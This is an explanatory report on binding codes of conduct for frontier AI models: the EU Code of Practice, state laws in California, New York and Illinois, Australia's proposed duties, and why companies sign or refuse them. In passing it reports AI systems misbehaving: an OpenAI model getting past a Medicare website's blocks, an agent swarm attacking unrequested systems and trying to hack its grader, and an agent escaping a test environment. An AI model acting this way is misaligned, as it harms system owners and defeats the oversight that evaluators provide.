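# How technology firms, startups and open-source developers respond to binding codes of conduct for frontier AI models

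## What the codes require and what makes them binding

A binding code of conduct for frontier AI is a set of rules, backed by legal penalties, on how a developer tests, documents, secures and releases its frontier models. These are the most capable general AI models of their time, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. For several years the companies that build them wrote their own safety rules, chose whether to publish them, and faced no legal consequence for dropping them. Since 2025 the European Union and three American states (California, New York and Illinois) have backed such rules with law, and Australia has announced that it will do the same. Some large laboratories have signed or endorsed these rules and others have refused. Startups and open-source developers have objected to rules that legislators aimed mainly at much bigger firms.

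Much of that quarrel depends on what a company has to do and what happens if it doesn't. The word "binding" covers very different arrangements. In the EU, a company is free to ignore the code but still has to obey the law that the code explains. The three states have no common code. Each large developer there writes and publishes its own safety rules, and can face a penalty for breaking them. Australia's government has named six duties, but companies don't owe them yet because Parliament has not legislated. The published safety framework, a developer's written account of how it assesses and limits severe risks, is common to all these places. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank analysis, treats this as an emerging consensus that has survived the US federal government's opposition to state rules.

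### The EU Code and the law behind it

The EU's AI Act places duties on every company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the European market. Such a model can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into other firms' products. Article 53 requires the provider to keep technical documentation, give usable information to firms that build on its model, adopt a policy for respecting EU copyright law, and publish a summary of its training data. For models with "systemic risk", roughly the most powerful ones, Article 55 also requires the provider to assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure, and test it, including by trying to provoke harmful behavior.

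That leaves open how much testing is enough and what the documentation should contain. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the EU Code) supplies the detail. According to the European Commission's official page, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), independent experts prepared the text, which was published on 10 July 2025 in three chapters. The Transparency and Copyright chapters are for all providers of general-purpose models. The first includes a standard form for documenting a model, and the second sets out practical steps for the copyright policy. The Safety and Security chapter is only for the few companies whose models carry systemic risk. A company that follows it writes a safety framework, assesses each covered model against that framework, and reports the results to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models. The Commission issued a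 separate template for the training-data summary, which is not in the Code.

Signing the Code mainly makes dealing with the regulator easier. The Commission and the AI Board, which is made up of member-state representatives, have accepted the Code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, and the Commission tells companies that signing will mean less paperwork and more legal certainty than any other route. Under the Code's preamble, however, adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

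A company that does not sign the Code has the same duties but must find another way to show that it meets them. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has to prove compliance on transparency and copyright by what the European Commission calls "alternative adequate means". The Commission lists 28 companies that signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, as well as a number of firms little known outside their own markets.

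Companies can choose whether to sign the Code, but they must comply with the AI Act either way. The Commission cannot fine a company merely for declining to sign or for breaking a commitment in the Code, but it can fine one for breaching the Act. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. That is 15 million euros for a company with a turnover of up to 500 million euros, and 3 billion euros for one with a turnover of 100 billion euros. The Act also directs the Commission to take a company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets the amount of a fine.

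Providers of new models have had these duties since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them or impose fines until 2 August 2026. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so some are still in their grace period as of December 2026.

### Which models the rules reach

The EU and the three states sort models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that a developer spends on training. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP. Anyone who knows two facts about a model can estimate the figure with a rule of thumb:

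training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the fragments of text from which it learns. The 6 is the approximate number of operations for each parameter and token. Running the model takes about two, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many, which adds four.

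At six operations per parameter per token, training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13, or 9 × 10^24, operations. The EU presumes systemic risk above 10^25, so this model falls just short and its provider has only the ordinary duties. A model with 400 billion parameters and 40 trillion tokens takes 9.6 × 10^25 operations. That is well over the EU threshold but just under the 10^26 threshold in California, New York and Illinois, so the model would come under the EU's strictest duties but none of the state laws.

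The state laws count the original training run together with any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The 400-billion-parameter model would therefore cross the threshold if its developer used another 4 or 5% of the original compute on reinforcement learning. For other models, counting every parameter can overstate the compute, because many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token, and only the active ones belong in the formula. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 50 billion at a time and learns from 30 trillion tokens comes to 9 × 10^24, the same as the first example.

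The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations. *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, compares this figure with the states' 10^26 but wrongly describes it as the threshold for general-purpose models. A model can be general-purpose in the EU's sense with far less compute (Commission guidelines use 10^23 operations as a rough indicator), so many small providers owe the Article 53 duties. A provider whose model exceeds 10^25 may still argue that it poses no systemic risk, and the Commission may designate a model below that threshold as posing one.

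The states add a test of company size. A "frontier developer" is anyone who trains a model using more than 10^26 operations. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Most duties apply only to large frontier developers. Because affiliates' revenue counts, a small laboratory inside a giant corporation is classed as large. Money raised from investors is not revenue, so a startup that has raised billions but sold very little is not classed as large.

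A startup that lightly fine-tunes someone else's huge model would seem to fall outside California's definition, which depends on the compute that a person "has used, or intends to use". The drafting is somewhat unclear, though, because the instruction to count the original training run appears right beside the words about modifying a preceding model.

Legislators use compute as a proxy for danger and know that the measure will become outdated. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definitions, but only the legislature can change them. New York's regulator can make its own rules (Gluck, *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*).

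Open-weight and open-source models are legally distinct, but people use the terms interchangeably, and most models that the press calls open-source are only open-weight. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model's trained parameters (its "weights"), but the developer may attach conditions and may publish nothing about how it trained the model. Meta's Llama licences, for instance, require very large companies to ask Meta for permission. An open-source model comes with a licence that lets anyone use, study, modify and share it. Definitions differ on what else the developer must publish. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, also expects the training code and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build something equivalent.

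The distinction matters legally in Europe, where the AI Act exempts some open-source models from part of the documentation duties. It matters much less under the US state laws. They define "deploy" as making a model available to others for use, modification or copying, which clearly includes releasing the weights. Neither California's law nor New York's list of exceptions contains an exemption for open models. New York exempts academic research at universities and Empire AI, a public research consortium. A chart in *State AI Safety Laws* (2026), by the accounting firm KPMG, shows no equivalent in California or Illinois.

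### California, New York and Illinois

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's law in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026 (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois followed in July 2026 with a law that takes effect on the same day, although its framework and audit duties do not apply until 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). As of December 2026, California's is the only one of the three laws in force.

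The texts overlap heavily, often word for word. The table follows the text of the California Legislature's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* as amended, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, except for the entry on Illinois penalties, which comes from the law firm Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

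| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
| Models covered | Over 10^26 training operations | The same, if developed, deployed or operating in New York | Over 10^26 training operations |
| Developers with full duties | Over $500 million revenue, with affiliates | The same | The same |
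| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from establishing it or having reason to believe it | 72 hours from having reason to believe it |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Registration with the state | None | Statement every two years, plus a share of the regulator's costs | Statement every year, plus a fee |
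| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | A separate maximum for repeat violations |

The core of each law is a framework that a large developer must, in California's words, "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish". It must cover ten topics, including how the company decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, how it protects unreleased weights from theft, when it brings in outside evaluators, and how it manages the risks of using a model inside the company before release. These topics all concern "catastrophic risk", which all three statutes define as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must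 also involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from control.

The state laws specify the topics a framework must cover, but the developer sets its own capability thresholds and chooses its own safeguards. Gluck observes that neither California's law nor New York's mandates any specific test. A company could in principle publish a framework that commits it to very little and then follow it. Some provisions counter this. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so it cannot weaken a commitment without disclosing the change. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its own compliance, unless the statements were reasonable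 and made in good faith. With each new model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators. These obligations still differ in kind from the EU's. Under Article 55, the Commission can object that a company's risk management is inadequate, whereas an attorney general's strongest case under the state laws will usually be that a company broke its own commitments.

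The systems also differ in what the public can see. The EU's signatories send their full safety reports to the AI Office. In the states, companies publish their frameworks and transparency reports on their websites. They may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but must describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the full text for five years. They also send the state confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

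Smaller frontier developers, those above 10^26 operations but below $500 million in revenue, must produce a basic transparency report, report critical safety incidents, and avoid misleading the public about catastrophic risk. But the penalty clauses in California and New York apply only to a *large* frontier developer, so a startup that managed to train a model of that size would face no fine under them for neglecting these duties. In California, employees who handle safety risks can still sue a frontier developer of any size for retaliation. New York's act has no such whistleblower protection, but Illinois has included one.

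The list of reportable incidents is short, though the deadlines look strict. Developers must report tampering with a model's weights, theft of the weights, or loss of control of a model if it results in death or bodily injury. They must also report harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass, and any case where a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A model that broke into a computer system but hurt nobody and did modest damage would often fall outside these categories. New York and Illinois set much shorter deadlines than California. Their 72 hours begin once the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so it cannot wait for an internal investigation to finish before reporting.

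Illinois is the only jurisdiction in the United States that requires an audit, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026). New York dropped a similar provision before its law was final. From 2028, a large developer in Illinois must hire an independent third-party auditor every year. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor sees the unredacted documents, though the company can insist on security measures, such as having the auditor read them on its premises. The audit report must cover whether the company substantially complied, any material deviations and the reasons for them, and the quality of its internal controls. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

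That is more than either of the other states requires, but it is an audit of whether companies meet their own standards, as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains. The statute does not require the auditors to judge whether those standards are any good or to test the model themselves.

The state fines are much smaller than the EU's. California's law can only penalise companies with revenue above $500 million, so its maximum fine of $1 million per violation is always less than 0.2% of a company's annual revenue. Fines for several violations would add up, and New York triples the maximum for repeat offenders. According to Gluck, New York also fines companies $1,000 a day for operating without a current disclosure statement or for filing false information in one. But a company with $50 billion in revenue would have to commit 1,500 separate violations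 in California to reach the 3% that the Commission could impose for one infringement. For firms of that size, any deterrent effect of the state laws must come largely from publicity and the prospect of an attorney general reading internal documents.

A federal law could displace much of this. California's statute does not apply where federal law preempts (overrides) it. All three states also let officials designate a federal reporting standard that is at least equivalent, and a developer can then comply with the state's rules by meeting that standard. Illinois will accept a federal standard only if it includes comparable independent audits.

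### Australia's six duties

Australia's proposal grew out of an incident on 18 June 2026, when an OpenAI model researching public spending on medicines got around the blocks on a Medicare statistics website and reached non-public files. EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) reports that the government said the model obtained no personal details. OpenAI told the government only in September, in a message to a generic inbox that officials check once a day, according to an AFP report in The Straits Times, *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026). The delay caused at least as much anger as the breach.

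Based on the published facts, this incident would probably not have been reportable under California's law. Nobody was killed or injured, the harm was far below the catastrophic threshold, and the model evaded the website's blocks, not OpenAI's.

On 10 November 2026 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced six duties for frontier AI companies that want to operate in the country. So (2026), in *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements*, lists them. Companies would have to:

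- keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment
- identify and reduce major risks from their models
- report cybersecurity incidents to the government
- allow independent assessment of their models
- publish and maintain safety and security frameworks
- adapt as standards change with the technology

The framework duty resembles what the American laws require. Independent assessment of the models themselves would go further than Illinois's audit of paperwork and controls, depending on who does the assessing and how much access they get. The last item could be the most demanding, because it would let the government raise the standard without passing a new act each time. Much depends on the wording, which has not been written yet.

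White reports in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* that a new regulator would supervise the companies alongside the existing Australian AI Safety Institute and could impose what the government calls "significant" penalties. The government has not said how large these would be. It has also set no compute threshold, and describes the companies covered only as developers of the most technologically advanced models. The government accepted all 18 recommendations from a separate review of the Medicare breach. These include considering a fixed deadline for reporting AI safety incidents and a possible criminal offence of "failure to prevent", but neither is among the six duties.

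The regulator has not yet been established and the requirements are not yet in place, although some coverage of the announcement said they were. *Australia is getting AI obligations, not an AI law* (Neely, 2026) reports that the government intends to legislate national AI standards in early 2027, but the government has announced no date for introducing a bill on the six duties. OpenAI has said it will work with the government on the drafting.

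## Why leading developers sign codes and endorse laws

The French laboratory Mistral AI was the first leading developer to commit to the EU Code. OpenAI followed on 11 July 2025, one day after the Commission published the text, according to MLex's *OpenAI commits to EU code of practice for general-purpose AI models* (2025). Anthropic announced on 21 July that it would sign, when Microsoft had said only that it probably would, PPC Land reported. Google announced on 30 July that it would sign. On 1 August, the Commission named Microsoft among the first 26 signatories, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025).

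OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each published reasons for signing the same code, and those reasons overlap less than one might expect.

### Legal certainty and familiar rules

The Commission promotes the Code mainly as a source of legal certainty, yet the companies hardly mention this benefit. OpenAI comes closest in *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe*, which made its signature conditional on formal approval by the AI Board. That condition is hard to explain unless official recognition was a large part of what OpenAI wanted. Without that recognition, a signatory would take on the Code's commitments and then have to argue from scratch that they satisfied the Act. The think tank interface expects that companies using other means of compliance may face closer scrutiny, which would make the Code the practical route for most. *Europe's General-Purpose AI Rulebook* (Jackson, 2025)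 reports that Meta cited legal uncertainty as a reason for refusing to sign, so lawyers evidently disagree on this point.

OpenAI and Anthropic speak much more openly about another reason, which is that the Code covers things they already do. OpenAI wrote that signing "reinforces" its existing measures, including the Preparedness Framework, a safety framework first published in 2023, and the system cards (reports on a model's abilities, limits and test results) that accompany its major releases. Anthropic wrote that the Code's mandatory frameworks build on its own Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties stricter safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. The Code's safety chapter centres on a document of this kind, so both companies had done much of the writing before the law required it, though by signing they gave up the freedom to drop the practice quietly.

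Anthropic also appeals to public trust, saying Europe will get the benefits of AI with little downside only if the public can see how companies handle safety. It says companies should be accountable for documenting how they find and reduce risks. Most of OpenAI's statement is about what it hoped to do next in the EU, including data centres, ChatGPT in Estonian secondary schools and national funds for AI startups. EU member states were already among its largest markets for subscribers and business customers. A company that hopes to sell to European governments has an obvious interest in signing their code, though OpenAI doesn't put it that way.

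All three companies attached reservations, and Google's were the sharpest. Kent Walker, president of global affairs at Google's parent company Alphabet, announced the decision in *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*. He thought the final text was better than the first version, but still feared that the Act and the Code would slow AI in Europe. He singled out departures from EU copyright law, steps that delay approvals and requirements that expose trade secrets. He contrasted these concerns with a forecast that AI could add 1.4 trillion euros a year to the EU economy by 2034. Google nevertheless signed the copyright chapter. In Walker's account, much depends on the Code "as applied", so his statement also gives the AI Office advance notice of the points Google expects to dispute.

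OpenAI asked the EU to keep compliance simple for European startups and small firms. It also wanted the EU to assess how its rules affect the supply of energy and training data. The supply of training data matters to OpenAI's own business at least as much as to any startup's.

Anthropic asked for flexibility. It had revised its own policy several times in less than two years, most recently to clarify which attackers one of its security standards covers, and it expected risk assessment methods to keep changing. It wanted groups such as the Frontier Model Forum to help establish common standards. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum, although Anthropic calls it a third-party organisation. Relying on it would leave the signatories with a large say in what counts as good practice.

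### A floor under competitors and a single rulebook

On 8 September 2025 Anthropic became the first large AI company to endorse California's SB 53, according to KQED. Governor Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024. In its endorsement, Anthropic (2025) praised SB 53 for requiring disclosure instead of the technical mandates in SB 1047, and for sparing smaller companies. It also wrote that SB 53 would formalise what Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft were already doing.

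Anthropic supports a law requiring what the main companies already do because they might otherwise stop. If careful testing delays each new model by a month, a laboratory that skips the tests can start selling a month before its rivals and take customers from those that keep testing. Every company might prefer that all of them test, but each would still be tempted to skip tests, especially as the models become more valuable. A legal duty on every company reduces the reward for skipping tests, so careful companies no longer lose customers by testing.

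This is a good argument for a binding rule, but it applies only partly to SB 53, which sets a minimum only for disclosure. A large developer can still weaken its safeguards openly, and its competitors then have the same incentive to follow as they did before the law. Anthropic seems to have understood this. It asked for later rules to require more detail about tests and safeguards, and for regulators to be able to update requirements. It also warned that the compute threshold could miss some powerful models. A company that only wanted its existing practices written into law would have had little reason to raise these points.

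Anthropic endorsed SB 53 despite preferring a federal law to a patchwork of state ones. OpenAI argues mainly for a single set of rules. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, its chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), describes a strategy of "reverse federalism", in which states pass matching laws until together they amount to a national standard. He wants the states to agree on published safety frameworks with risk assessments, incident reporting and independent audits, and to leave national security testing to federal experts with access to classified systems. He says that requirements beyond this core risk "policy creep", which would confuse consumers and divert developers' resources, especially at startups.

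Arguing for uniform laws also means arguing against the next state that wants to try something new. But Lehane's core includes audits like Illinois's, so he isn't asking states to settle on the weakest of the three laws. He also argues on democratic grounds that governments, "not solely" the laboratories, should make the critical decisions about frontier safety.

### Three plans for regulation

By the middle of 2026 the US government was already regulating frontier models, but with few established rules. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) reports that a Commerce Department order restricting foreign access forced Anthropic to pull its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models in June, and that OpenAI agreed to offer GPT-5.6 first to partners that the government approved. Lehane concluded that companies needed "a consistent and repeatable approach",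 which makes the wish for legal certainty explicit. A company may well prefer demanding but predictable rules if it otherwise cannot tell whether officials will let it sell a finished product.

The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all published plans within about five weeks, starting with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in June. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he explained that Anthropic had backed transparency laws because nobody yet knew what form the dangers would take, and a detailed law might have missed them. He thought Claude Mythos Preview, a model with formidable hacking abilities, had settled that question. He now wanted mandatory outside testing for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could accelerate the other three. Under his plan, the government could block a release only over these risks,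 and the law would have to include protections against political favouritism.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, published his plan in the Financial Times on 1 July, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind followed on 14 July. The table compares the plans' main features. Amodei modelled his on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft. Hassabis modelled his on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private, industry-funded body that polices American brokers under federal supervision. Altman cited the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and global aviation and financial standards.

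| | Amodei | Altman | Hassabis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | FAA | IAEA | FINRA |
| Main institution | A US federal regulator | A US-led international forum | A US standards body, mostly funded by industry |
| Who examines models | A government agency, or private evaluators that the government authorises | Independent experts, among others | The standards body, with federal agencies and national laboratories |
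| What happens to a company that fails or refuses | The government can block or reverse a release | It loses access to technology that the forum shares | Nothing at first; later, it cannot deploy the model in the US |

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) finds that all three men want outsiders to test frontier models before public release, want a body that can restrict access to dangerous models, and want the United States to lead. These proposals go well beyond what the state laws require.

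According to Axios, Amodei and Hassabis disagree over whether the government alone should make the final decision. Amodei would give a federal agency the power to block a release from the start. Hassabis would begin with voluntary reviews of up to 30 days before release and make passing compulsory once the tests were shown to work. In an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), he said he wanted a board with an independent majority and hoped the body could be working before the end of the year. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the Securities and Exchange Commission would oversee it. The SEC has the clearest legal authority to delegate powers to an industry body, but testing models for help with biological weapons is far from its usual work.

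Amodei and Hassabis differ less than the labels FAA and FINRA suggest. Amodei would accept private evaluators under government inspection, and Hassabis would eventually let a failed test keep a model off the American market. They differ more on timing and on which models to examine. Amodei uses a compute threshold. Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* would use scores on regularly updated benchmarks. Benchmarks would catch a capable model that took little compute to train, but they would also give a developer that wanted to avoid review a reason to score badly. Hassabis expects the "Frontier Lab" label to be prestigious enough that companies will want it. His framework would cover open and closed models from any country, exempt everything below the frontier, and could coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories.

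Altman's plan concerns how countries should deal with one another, so it doesn't compete directly with the other two. At home, OpenAI wants the federal government to lead testing through the existing Center for AI Standards and Innovation. SiliconANGLE identifies enforcement as a weakness of the international forum. Inspectors can visit a nuclear enrichment plant, but outsiders can see little of what happens inside a data centre.

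### From testing models to slowing them down

Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that testing would not be enough and called on companies to slow the rate at which they improve their models' capabilities. He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the AI company Hugging Face, and had tried to hack the grader that was evaluating them. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet. He had seen little use in the pause that campaigners proposed in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment (making AI systems behave as intended), but he believed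 that an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei's first step was to give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, so they could check a company's training processes as well as its finished models. Anthropic committed to this alone. This step comes first because competitors have little reason to rely on a promise to go slowly if they can't check it. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and finally democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei warned that some coordination between companies would be legally difficult without government support. Antitrust law is presumably the main obstacle, since it restricts agreements between competitors to hold back their products. This gives the companies another reason to want legislation, which could permit a slowdown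 that they might not lawfully be able to arrange themselves.

White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that Altman also promised to admit embedded evaluators. Elon Musk also backed the proposal, and Hassabis called its direction correct but said some elements would need reassessing. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, was more reserved. He supported independent evaluation but said that "a handful of entities" could not be left in control.

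In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation that would limit how fast AI can improve itself. The legislation would also include risk assessment, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, and wider measures to pace development. Amodei still rejected a full stop as infeasible and undesirable. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei mostly asserts rather than argues that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. This complaint matters because a speed limit is the right remedy only if the extra time is enough to solve the problem.

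On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made their own proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want laboratories to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. As Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before it passed each one. For the measure they adopted an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, whose call for industry-wide limits Stanciuc (2026) had covered in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* a week earlier. The measure is perplexity, which captures how well a model predicts text:

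perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and one that gives each a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. Lower scores are better, so a ceiling on capability would be a minimum perplexity. Comparing different companies' models would require testing them on the same text, which none of the companies had used in training, and adjusting for differences in how the models divide text into tokens. A larger difficulty is that a developer can use reinforcement learning to make a model much better at carrying out tasks without making it any better at predicting text.

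Altman and Brockman suggest that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. They don't say where to set that limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that crossed it. The proposal would need all three details before it could become a binding code.

### Whether the support costs anything

Critics reply that a company that helps to write a rule can steer it towards what the company already does, then get credit for signing without having to change much. The companies' own statements partly support this. OpenAI wrote that its safety work had been instrumental in "informing the development of a workable Code of Practice", and Google thanked the EU for the chance to comment on drafts. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped to negotiate the AI Act, told the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that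 model providers had "obtained important concessions" and so had no excuse for not upholding the Code. In California, amendments cut SB 53's maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a State Assembly committee analysis that lists Anthropic among the bill's supporters. The smaller penalty made the bill easier to support, though this isn't evidence that Anthropic asked for the cut.

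OpenAI faces a harsher version of the charge. Fortune (2026) reported in April that Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 53, had accused OpenAI of using intimidation to undermine the bill while legislators were debating it. By July Lehane was praising the same law as the start of a national standard. Anthropic's record is also awkward, since White reports that shortly before Amodei's September essay the company decided not to submit its Claude Mythos 5.1 model to the UK AI Security Institute for testing. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questioned whether the industry should police itself at all, and noted that Amodei was calling for a slowdown while Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A separate literature covers the related charge that such rules protect the leaders from competitors.

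The companies answer partly by pointing to sacrifices. Amodei says that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for its mission. OpenAI says that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from a closed test environment. Outsiders can't easily tell how large either sacrifice was.

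Anthropic's argument about competitive pressure is a better reply. A rule that matches current practice requires almost no change when a company endorses it, but it constrains the company later, when a rival is ahead and the company would like to test or disclose less. On this view, it doesn't matter that the rule was easy to endorse, provided it is hard to escape afterwards. The EU Code, which is backed by the AI Act's fines, is harder to escape than SB 53.

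It is harder to argue that the 2026 plans merely relabel existing practice. Amodei is asking for the government to have the power to block his own company's products, and he did so around the time Anthropic had to withdraw two of them. But endorsing a law that Congress may never pass commits a company to little. Anthropic has made a more concrete concession by starting to work with embedded evaluators, although its commitment to do so remains voluntary.

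## Why some companies refuse, ask for delay or prefer voluntary commitments

Meta is the most prominent company to have refused the EU Code outright. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, announced the decision on 18 July 2025, eight days after the Commission published the text. His two main objections, quoted in Kroet's *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*, were that the Code creates legal uncertainties for model developers and that it contains measures "which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". He also predicted that this over-reach would hold back frontier models in Europe and the European companies that want to build on them.

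Signing the Code carries a risk that may explain the complaint about uncertainty. A signatory publicly promises to do things that the Code often describes in general terms, and even keeping every promise doesn't conclusively prove that it has complied with the Act. Kaplan didn't say which provisions worried Meta, so it is hard to tell whether he had this in mind. Still, the Commission promotes the Code as the more certain route, and Kroet reports that companies outside it can expect more inspections.

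xAI accepted one part of the Code and rejected the rest. In July 2025 it posted on X that it supported AI safety and would sign the Safety and Security chapter. It thought other parts of the Act and the Code would do serious harm to innovation, and it called the copyright provisions over-reach. xAI therefore signed the chapter that demands the most work, while Meta would not sign even the much lighter Transparency chapter. Google shared the worry about copyright and signed anyway.

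Neither company appears to have changed its position by December 2026. The Commission still lists xAI under the safety chapter alone, and there is no sign that Meta has signed any of the three chapters. Meta doesn't object to every EU code of practice, though. In August, De Biase (2026) reported in *Anche Meta accetta lo standard europeo per la trasparenza dei contenuti* that the company had agreed to a separate code on telling people when AI has produced what they see or read.

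### Whether the Code goes beyond the Act

Commitment 8 of the safety chapter is a good test of Kaplan's second objection because it deals with how a company organises itself, which firms usually want regulators to leave alone. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses the commitment's three measures. Measure 8.1 requires a company to allocate four responsibilities for systemic risk: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. For example, a board committee might oversee the risks of a new model, while the head of research owns them, a chief risk officer monitors them and internal auditors check that the arrangement works. Measure 8.2 requires the company to give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. Measure 8.3 requires it to promote a "healthy risk culture".

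Article 55 of the Act contains none of this and does not specify who at a company should be in charge of systemic risk. On a literal reading, Kaplan was right that the Code includes measures beyond those in the Act.

It is much less clear that these measures go *far beyond the scope* of the Act. A code that only repeated the Act would be useless, and under Article 56 codes of practice should cover measures and procedures for managing systemic risk. Recital 114, in the Act's explanatory preamble, gives "accountability and governance processes" as an example of what a company might put in place. Recitals do not create duties, though courts use them to interpret the articles. The division into four roles is the Code's own, but it adds detail to governance processes that the legislators had already mentioned.

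Meta would have a better case over outside testing. The same recital refers to either internal or independent external testing, but the Code expects signatories to use independent external evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified.

The Commission's analysis also gives some support to Kaplan's first objection. It focuses on Measure 8.1 because "the need for clarification is greatest here", and interprets the measure from its wording, context and purpose, and from general principles of EU law. It came out on 28 October 2026, more than a year after the first companies signed. But it includes a detailed checklist, so a company signing now would know better what it was agreeing to than Meta could have known in July 2025.

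### What a company avoids by refusing

A company that refuses to sign the Code can organise its risk management without the four roles, and the AI Office cannot hold it to commitments specific to the Code. The company must still meet every duty in the Act and faces the same fines, but it does not get the credit that the Commission can give for commitments under the Code.

Companies that reject the Code have less freedom to do things differently than it may seem. Commission guidelines from July 2025 suggest that non-signatories compare their own measures with those in the Code and explain the gaps, so they may still end up working through it line by line.

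The AI Office began to use its enforcement powers in August 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, infers from the requests that the Office expects companies to have signed the Code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". This matters most for xAI, which dislikes the copyright chapter and has to satisfy the Office on copyright without it.

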